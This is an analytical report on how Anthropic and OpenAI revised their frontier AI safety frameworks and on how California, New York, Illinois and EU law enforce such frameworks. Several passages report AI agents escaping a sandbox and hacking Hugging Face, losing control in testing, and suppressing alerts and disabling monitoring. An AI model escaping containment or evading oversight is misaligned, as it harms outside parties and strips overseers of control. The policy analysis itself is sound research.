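Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

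| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied duty whenever safeguards fell short | A duty to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft by states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation to the industry |
| Automated AI research | A first threshold at the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a second at dramatic acceleration | One threshold, at two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
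| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of goals that Anthropic grades itself on, and calls "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some internal models |

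Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, so the rewrite didn't make any current model less safe. It reduced the company's commitments for future models, which were going to be the most expensive to safeguard. According to GovAI, the old policy started with strong safeguards and let Anthropic reduce them if competitors had weaker ones, while the new policy starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

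The timing of the change to the AI research thresholds also fits the incentive model. Anthropic removed the first of them two weeks after admitting, in its finding on Claude Opus 4.6, that it was getting hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. A crossing would have obliged the company to publish an argument that it had addressed the risk of a misaligned model. But it had already promised a similar report for every stronger model, so dropping the threshold saved it little work in the short run. If incentives did drive the change, the security requirement is the more likely reason, because meeting it would have been a far greater burden.

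### What versions 3.1 to 3.4 put back

None of the four updates between April and July restored the duty to pause. Version 3.1 came closest. Readers had asked for clearer language, so Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy didn't require it. Anthropic said this had also been true of version 3.0. The added sentence leaves the company free to pause voluntarily, as any company already is.

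The updates did add some oversight, mainly by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside reviews. They also changed two thresholds. In version 3.0, a model reached the upper weapons threshold if it could significantly help an expert team make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. After version 3.3, the model has to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the weapon only has to be comparable to COVID-19. The first change raises the threshold and the second lowers it, so it's hard to say whether a given model would cross it sooner or later than before. The edit looks more like an attempt to describe the danger properly than to escape a duty.

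Version 3.1 made the threshold for AI research harder to reach by specifying that AI had to double the pace of progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't count. The difference is large because doubling research effort doesn't usually double progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

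Version 3.4 added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would be without them. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI kept it at the old pace, AI would have doubled the rate of progress but the model would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That is believable, but both clarifications resolved an ambiguity in a way that delays the company's most expensive duties.

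### OpenAI's two frameworks and the missing third

OpenAI's trial framework of December 2023 graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI graded each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the second grade was Medium or lower, and keep developing it only if that grade was High or lower.

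Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025, kept two levels and three categories. OpenAI removed the thresholds for persuasion, nuclear and radiological threats, and most kinds of autonomy, but kept those for AI improving itself.

When OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, it removed a standard for judging its safeguards. Models at those levels needed no special safeguards, but a High model's safeguards had to make it no more dangerous than a Medium one. Now OpenAI has to show only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it decides what is sufficient. The 2023 test was imprecise because OpenAI graded the model itself, both with and without safeguards, but critics could still judge the second grade against a stated standard.

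OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework on 18 August 2026. It said the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The first changes in practice made its rules stricter. OpenAI made its new monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped in July because the company had underestimated what that model could do.

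The new framework does not appear to have come out by early December. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the 2025 version, which it had called out of date two weeks earlier. Because of the delay, OpenAI will write its Critical standard while selling a Critical model and knowing which tests that model's safeguards pass. If Astra failed the standard, the company would have to withdraw or restrict its best product, so it will be strongly tempted to write one that Astra narrowly passes.

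### Clauses about competitors

Both companies have written down what they may do if a rival is less careful. These clauses matter a lot in the incentive model because half the cost of declaring comes from customers who move to a rival.

| Policy | When the company may do less | What it owes in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a bad actor whose recklessness is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consultation with governments |
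| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards | A serious effort to persuade the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | A public announcement, and safeguards that remain stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No event needed, unless Anthropic clearly leads or its rivals all have strong safeguards | Risk Reports, with approval by the board and trust if the argument relies heavily on competitors' risks |

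In less than three years, Anthropic went from allowing weaker safeguards only in emergencies to a rule that makes them the normal case. GovAI points out that the 2024 clause had already made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, though it was in a footnote and few people seem to have noticed. The clause was also easier to use than OpenAI's, because Anthropic needed only a forecast about a rival, while OpenAI has to wait until the rival has released something.

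One company's use of a clause like these can trigger another's. If one company relaxes its safeguards because a careless rival has released a dangerous model, a third may cite both to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this decline, but not every company can keep such a promise, because two companies can't each be more protective than the other.

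Version 3.0 has an unusual clause that can strengthen Anthropic's safeguards in response to a competitor's. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model for this.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor. The pressure to cut corners is greatest in such a race, and most readers of the 2023 policy probably had that situation in mind.

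### The argument over dropping the pause

Anthropic's main defence is that a lone pause might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Suppose Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and the rest of the industry adds six. Pausing can remove at most that one point. If rivals became a fifth more dangerous without a careful competitor to copy, or one whose evidence governments took seriously, their share would rise to 7.2 points, which is more than the original total of seven.

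Anthropic's second defence is that the thresholds didn't work as it had hoped. In its announcement of version 3.0, the company says it had expected that crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence of danger to show governments and other companies. Instead it was in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and those results were ambiguous too. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A company that paused on evidence like that would have found it hard to persuade others to pause too.

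Some of the higher safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company says it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet. The pause would then have stayed in the policy but become meaningless, and hardly anyone outside the company would have been able to tell.

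GovAI reacted negatively at first but came to find this persuasive. It thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and explain why, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

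Critics reply that a promise to pause is only useful when pausing is against the company's interest. If the company can withdraw the promise whenever it expects pausing to do it too much harm, they argue, the promise never constrained it, and people who relied on it were misled. Some of those people had publicly defended Anthropic or gone to work there. GovAI accepts part of this criticism. It says Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

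The critics' best evidence is how little had changed when Anthropic gave up the promise. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and everyone involved knew that a careful company might fall behind careless ones. In its first policy, Anthropic refused to treat a rival's dangerous model as an excuse. The promise had also never been tested. Anthropic admits in version 3.0 that the situation it describes, in which it pauses while others carry on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

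A pause could also have changed what others did, which the argument about a lone pause tends to leave out. In the example above, if Anthropic's decision to stop alarmed governments or rivals enough to cut the others' risk from six points to five, the total would fall from seven points to five. GovAI agrees that a pause would have been a credible signal and might have helped solve the collective problem. Admitting in a Risk Report that the danger is too high, and then justifying carrying on, won't have the same effect.

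The dispute depends on how a pause would influence everyone else, and there is almost no evidence about that because no leading company has tried a long one. Anthropic's argument may well be right as policy, but it is a much weaker explanation of why the company let people believe otherwise for more than two years. The experience with ambiguous tests and the slow pace of regulation were new in 2026, and they justify changing how the thresholds worked, but they don't obviously justify removing the consequence of crossing them.

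### Slowing down without a rule

Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the main reasons were to improve the security of Anthropic's weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no particular security incident had prompted the decision. This supports the defenders' view that the company can act cautiously without an obligation, though outsiders can't check how much of the delay was due to safety.

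Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the wait could lengthen over time. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

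In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once such a process takes off, six more generations of Claude would pass before the models reached the capabilities he fears. The waiting periods would then total 84 days. He would prefer to stop altogether. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping both "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI couldn't be built safely.

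Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait much longer, 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has therefore accepted on its own about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it thinks they should all face. The incentive model would predict roughly this from leaders who take the danger seriously but also worry about losing customers.

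### Shared thresholds

If thresholds put a company at a disadvantage against its competitors, the obvious remedy is to give every company the same ones. Under Anthropic's recommendations to the industry, a developer would have to make a strong argument at each threshold that it had contained the risk. For the most dangerous models, this would probably include security good enough to resist well-resourced attackers, including states that had not joined a credible safety scheme. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do this by agreement until governments take on the role.

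OpenAI has moved in the same direction. On 21 September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI made its most ambitious proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. The post argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people.

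*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that passing each successive threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Downes, who writes about technology and education, thinks this is a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

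That criticism is too harsh on the second principle, which applies the if-then commitment to everyone at once. But he has a point about the first. A limit that can move needs someone to decide when it moves, and the post doesn't name anyone. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post also doesn't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

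OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of about 20, and if it improves to one in ten, its perplexity falls to about 10. OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ". The measure is continuous and easy to compute, and a company can't change it by redefining a phrase like "reasonably hardened".

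Perplexity would still be a poor threshold by itself. Scores depend on which text the testers choose, how the model divides it into pieces, and whether the model saw it in training. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model far more dangerous without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Language models also overtook people at guessing the next word years ago, so the score can't measure how far a model's intelligence exceeds a person's, which the limit is supposed to control. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That criterion is more sensible, but somebody would have to work out which perplexity score, if any, corresponds to it.

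The post argues that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. In the incentive model, a shared threshold cuts the cost of declaring from $600 million to $300 million, which makes declaring the cheapest choice as long as everyone complies.

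A shared threshold also makes cheating more profitable. A company that skipped its tests while its rivals waited could take customers from them. If those customers were worth $300 million, testing less would cost the company only $20 million overall, against $300 million for complying. A fine would have to exceed $280 million to make complying cheaper, even if the company were certain to pay it. A shared threshold would therefore depend on a checker and a penalty, which the post leaves out. Companies that set their limits together could also raise them together once all of them wanted to release the next model, unless someone outside the industry had to agree.

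### How to tell learning from retreat

A company can loosen a rule in good faith, and a framework that never changed would soon be useless. The direction of many edits is therefore better evidence of a company's motives than the direction of one. A company that is learning should find some of its old rules too strict and others too lax, and correct both. If nearly all its edits reduce its obligations, incentives are the more likely explanation. Anthropic's October 2024 revision does fairly well by this standard, but its clarifications of the AI research threshold do not.

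The timing of an edit also helps show why a company made it. A company that edits a rule a year before any model is near the threshold could hardly be doing so to let a particular model through. A company that edits it eight days before the rule applies could be, so it should have to give a better reason. That reason ought to be something it has learned since it wrote the old rule, such as a failed test or an unexpected attack, and not an argument that was already available when it made the promise.

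It would help if companies published a comparison each time they changed a rule. For one release after the change, Anthropic or OpenAI could state what the old rule would have required of the new model and what the company did. If the two matched, the change was probably harmless. If the old rule would have delayed the model by three months, readers could judge whether the company's explanation justified avoiding that delay.

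Two policy changes could soon provide evidence on whether incentives move the thresholds. Anthropic might lengthen its 14-day wait before a law requires it to, or shorten it the first time a competitor gets ahead. OpenAI still has to publish its Critical standard, and the first question will be whether Astra's safeguards needed further work to meet it.

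## Whether the law makes company levels binding

Since January 2026, California has been able to penalise a large AI company for breaking its own safety framework. The state requires the company to publish a framework, follow it and tell the truth about following it, but doesn't set the capability levels. A voluntary promise therefore becomes a legal duty once the company writes it into its framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

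American regulators have long treated privacy policies much the same way. A company chooses what to promise about its customers' data, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, can act if the company breaks that promise. Legislators who use this method for AI don't have to define "High" or "Critical", and the rules can change as fast as companies rewrite their frameworks, but the companies end up writing the rules they have to obey.

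### What California's SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025), as enacted and archived by AGORA, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a company that used 6 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold. Only covered developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, defined as "large frontier developers", must have a framework.

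Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework, which must describe its approach to ten subjects. The most relevant here are how it defines and tests thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, which safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The others are outside standards, outside assessors, updates to the framework, security for unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance and the risks of internal use. The thresholds may be "multiple-tiered", so California allows but does not require levels like High and Critical.

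A catastrophe under SB 53 can be much smaller than one under OpenAI's framework. The law covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds concern thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 without reaching OpenAI's High threshold.

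This mismatch may be one reason why OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents for regulators. It also creates some doubt about which text binds them. If a company's legal framework is separate from the document that contains its famous levels, breaking a promise in that document may not breach the duty to comply with the framework. A false statement about the promise could still be illegal, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

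With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

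The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception doesn't extend to a company's duty to comply with its own framework. A company that honestly misreads its framework may therefore escape liability for misleading the public but still be liable for failing to comply.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs a framework. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company used a model without a promised safeguard for 100 days, a court could impose up to $100 million if it counted each day as a violation, but only $1 million if it counted the decision as a single violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Employees who work on these risks can sue if the company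 retaliates against them for reporting a breach, but the law doesn't give customers, rivals or watchdog groups a right to sue.

SB 53's sponsors had wanted a stricter law. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the changes that softened the bill, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and adding the good-faith exception.

### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the July break-in

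Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither, so it didn't qualify.

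SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, and KQED takes this exclusion to cover OpenAI's test. I doubt the exclusion is that broad, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. Even without the exclusion, California would have had to show both deception and an increased risk, so OpenAI may still have been right not to report the attack under SB 53.

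Later events may fit this category better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI had to report this to the state, the public might never see the report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the public records law.

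In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal covered conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, a description that fits the Hugging Face attack fairly well. OpenAI opposed an earlier California bill in 2024 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

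The duty to follow a framework applies whether or not anyone is hurt. California could therefore sue a company that broke its framework in an incident, even if the company didn't have to report that incident.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the Act's framework duties and definition of catastrophic risk are identical to California's. A company could probably use one document for both states.

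Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can voluntarily sign the Act's Code of Practice to show how they will meet those duties. Signatories define tiers of systemic risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. These tiers are closer to the levels in company frameworks than anything the American laws require.

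| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audits from January 2028 | Published July 2025; fines under the AI Act from August 2026 |
| Capability levels | Company defines thresholds; tiers optional | Same as California | Company describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | Signatory defines risk tiers |
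| Duty to follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes for signatories, as a way of complying with the AI Act |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Varies with the harm |
| Compulsory compliance audit | No | No | Every year | No annual audit, though the Code expects outside evaluation in many cases |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
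| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*, and the New York deadline and penalty come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The European maximum is far higher, at 3 per cent of turnover. For a company with $30 billion in turnover, that would be $900 million, enough to change the result of the incentive calculation for most of its choices. But the Code requires signatories to publish their frameworks only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may see less than under SB 53.

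In its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI asked California to treat companies that had signed the European Code as complying with state requirements. The enacted law doesn't do this. It lets federal rules replace its incident-reporting duties if the state finds those rules at least equivalent, but a company still needs a published framework.

New York could eventually set more legal requirements for levels than California has. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules. The department might use those powers to require pass marks, for example, though a company could argue that this went beyond a law about publishing and following a framework.

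A federal challenge could also overturn all three state laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. xAI has sued over another California transparency law, arguing that compulsory disclosure violates its freedom of speech and its trade secret rights. In a commentary on that case, Sokhansanj says he thinks other developers could use the same arguments against future transparency rules. A court might be more sympathetic to those arguments if a state forced a company to publish opinions about danger than if it required dates and test results.

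### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, publicly alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required, and that SB 53 made this a violation of state law. Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so the group could not take the complaint to court itself.

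OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework and called its own wording "ambiguous", according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests had not shown such autonomy in that model, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

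OpenAI's reading has some basis in its framework, where it lists the danger of a skilled, autonomous hacker escaping control as one reason to worry about High models. If the safeguards exist to prevent that danger, a model without autonomy may not need them. OpenAI also calls the safeguards "guidelines". But autonomy appears in the description of the risk, not in the requirement itself. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. On the wording alone, I think the critics have the better argument.

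The safety report may not be enough to defend OpenAI. If it materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework with a justification. If it only explained what the framework had always meant, a court would have to find that meaning in the original text. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model.

OpenAI also used a cautious standard of proof to decide that the High rating applied and a more lenient one to decide that some of its consequences did not. According to its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution, without "definitive evidence". For long-range autonomy, it accepted that the model had not shown the ability, though it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI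 model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

The requirement covers large-scale internal use, so releasing GPT-5.3-Codex to customers wouldn't by itself break it. In court, California would have to show how widely OpenAI's own staff used the model, when they started, and which safeguards were already running, and outsiders don't have these facts. OpenAI might be able to show that its ordinary monitoring met the High standard even though it thought the standard didn't apply. That claim would be hard to disprove because the framework sets no pass mark for these safeguards.

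Nolan reports that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed by early December, so there has been no ruling on what the framework meant. OpenAI still maintains that it complied.

The same safeguard came up again after the July break-in. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Fortune reported that experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the protections for large-scale internal deployment. The February defence would be much weaker here because California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of coordinated agents, which looks a lot like long-range autonomy. OpenAI's better argument would be that running a hacking test isn't "deployment". If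 a court accepted that, a company could run thousands of agents in tests without triggering the safeguard, however dangerous the models were.

### What California and the FTC have relied on

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. The front page of the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, so the suit is not mainly a test of SB 53.

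The complaint relies on OpenAI's public promises. The company had repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, and the state calls those statements misleading. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That allegation resembles a claim under SB 53, but the complaint's opening paragraphs don't mention that law or the Preparedness Framework, or accuse OpenAI of giving a model the wrong rating.

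A breach of SB 53 could still support the case, because California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, and courts let plaintiffs use a breach of another law to prove the unlawful practice. The state probably had good reasons not to base its case mainly on SB 53. That law carries only a modest penalty, whereas California wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the disputed practices. A nuisance claim also doesn't require a broken promise, so OpenAI can't defeat it by pointing to loose wording in a framework.

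OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He cited the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to that number but refused to give investigators details of all the incidents.

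California may have another way to enforce safety promises. Its Attorney General approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If the committee reviewed a model badly or not at all, the state could perhaps enforce the agreement without proving that anyone had been misled.

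The FTC's inquiries are at an earlier stage. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was investigating possible consumer-protection violations. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Safety frameworks could easily be relevant evidence because they describe the companies' safeguards, but the agency has not publicly accused either company of breaking its framework or misreporting a level.

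### False statements to customers

The FTC can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Suppose a developer tells hospitals that its model is below the company's threshold for cyberattacks, when its own testers have concluded that it is above. A hospital choosing software would care about that, so the statement could well be deceptive even if the hospital never suffered an attack.

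The vaguer a level is, the harder it is to prove that anyone lied about it. "Every agent session is monitored" is a factual claim, and records can prove it false. "The model does not reach Critical" is a judgment, but a regulator can still check whether the company ran the tests it described and whether the results supported its conclusion. Greg Brockman's personal opinion that OpenAI had reached AGI carries much less legal risk for the company.

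The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. It gets an order telling the company what to do, and fines can follow if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. A similar order against an AI company could require it to follow its framework and let an outsider check that it does, and violations could bring much larger penalties than SB 53 allows.

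State consumer-protection laws allow immediate fines. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and judges can count each misled customer separately, so misleading 10,000 customers could bring fines of $25 million, compared with the $1 million in SB 53. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation among the state's claims. The lawsuit shows that a state is willing to treat an AI company's safety claims as ordinary statements about a product, although the case isn't about capability levels.

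After the July break-in, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They could make that threat under those laws without having their own versions of SB 53.

### False statements to investors

Securities law could be the most expensive risk for a company about to list its shares. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reported in June that OpenAI was planning to list within weeks. OpenAI had still not listed when Amazon finished paying for its OpenAI shares that summer.

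The main American anti-fraud rule for securities, Rule 10b-5, already applies to private companies when they sell shares. It prohibits false statements of material fact, and half-truths that leave out a material fact, in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Until April 2026, an AGI declaration would easily have been material, because it could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. A Critical rating might be material now, since it can delay a product and add to the cost of developing it. Investors who sue under this rule have to show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

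The standard becomes stricter once a company files a registration statement, the document it must give investors before a public offering. If the document contains a material falsehood, investors who bought the shares can sue the company under section 11 of the Securities Act without proving intent to deceive. Suppose a company states in its registration statement that an independent team confirmed its safeguards for a Critical model, then sells 100 million shares at $100 each. If the team never confirmed them, and the price falls to $80 when this becomes public, the investors could claim up to $2 billion. That is 2,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, though the company would not owe damages for any part of the fall that it could show had other causes.

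Opinions in the document carry some risk too. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead investors if the company doesn't believe it, or omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. A company that wrote "we believe this model is below our Critical threshold" could be wrong without breaking the law, but it would risk liability if it didn't disclose that its safety advisers had concluded the opposite. Predictions are also riskier than usual in an initial public offering, because the legal protection that listed companies have for forecasts doesn't apply there. A promised date for an "automated AI researcher" would need a reasonable basis.

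Securities law protects investors, though, and their interests differ from the public's. If a company accurately told shareholders that it may release dangerous models with weak safeguards because a rival has done so, they would have little to sue over. The threat of lawsuits is therefore more likely to make companies honest about their levels than to make them cautious.

### Whether these laws reward vague promises

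Critics of SB 53 can fairly object that it punishes the companies that promise most. Suppose one developer promises that its model will refuse at least 95 per cent of harmful requests, but the model refuses only 92 per cent in tests. A second promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and releases a model that refuses 80 per cent. The first has violated its framework, while the second can argue that 80 per cent was sufficient. This gives the first company a reason to remove the number from its framework.

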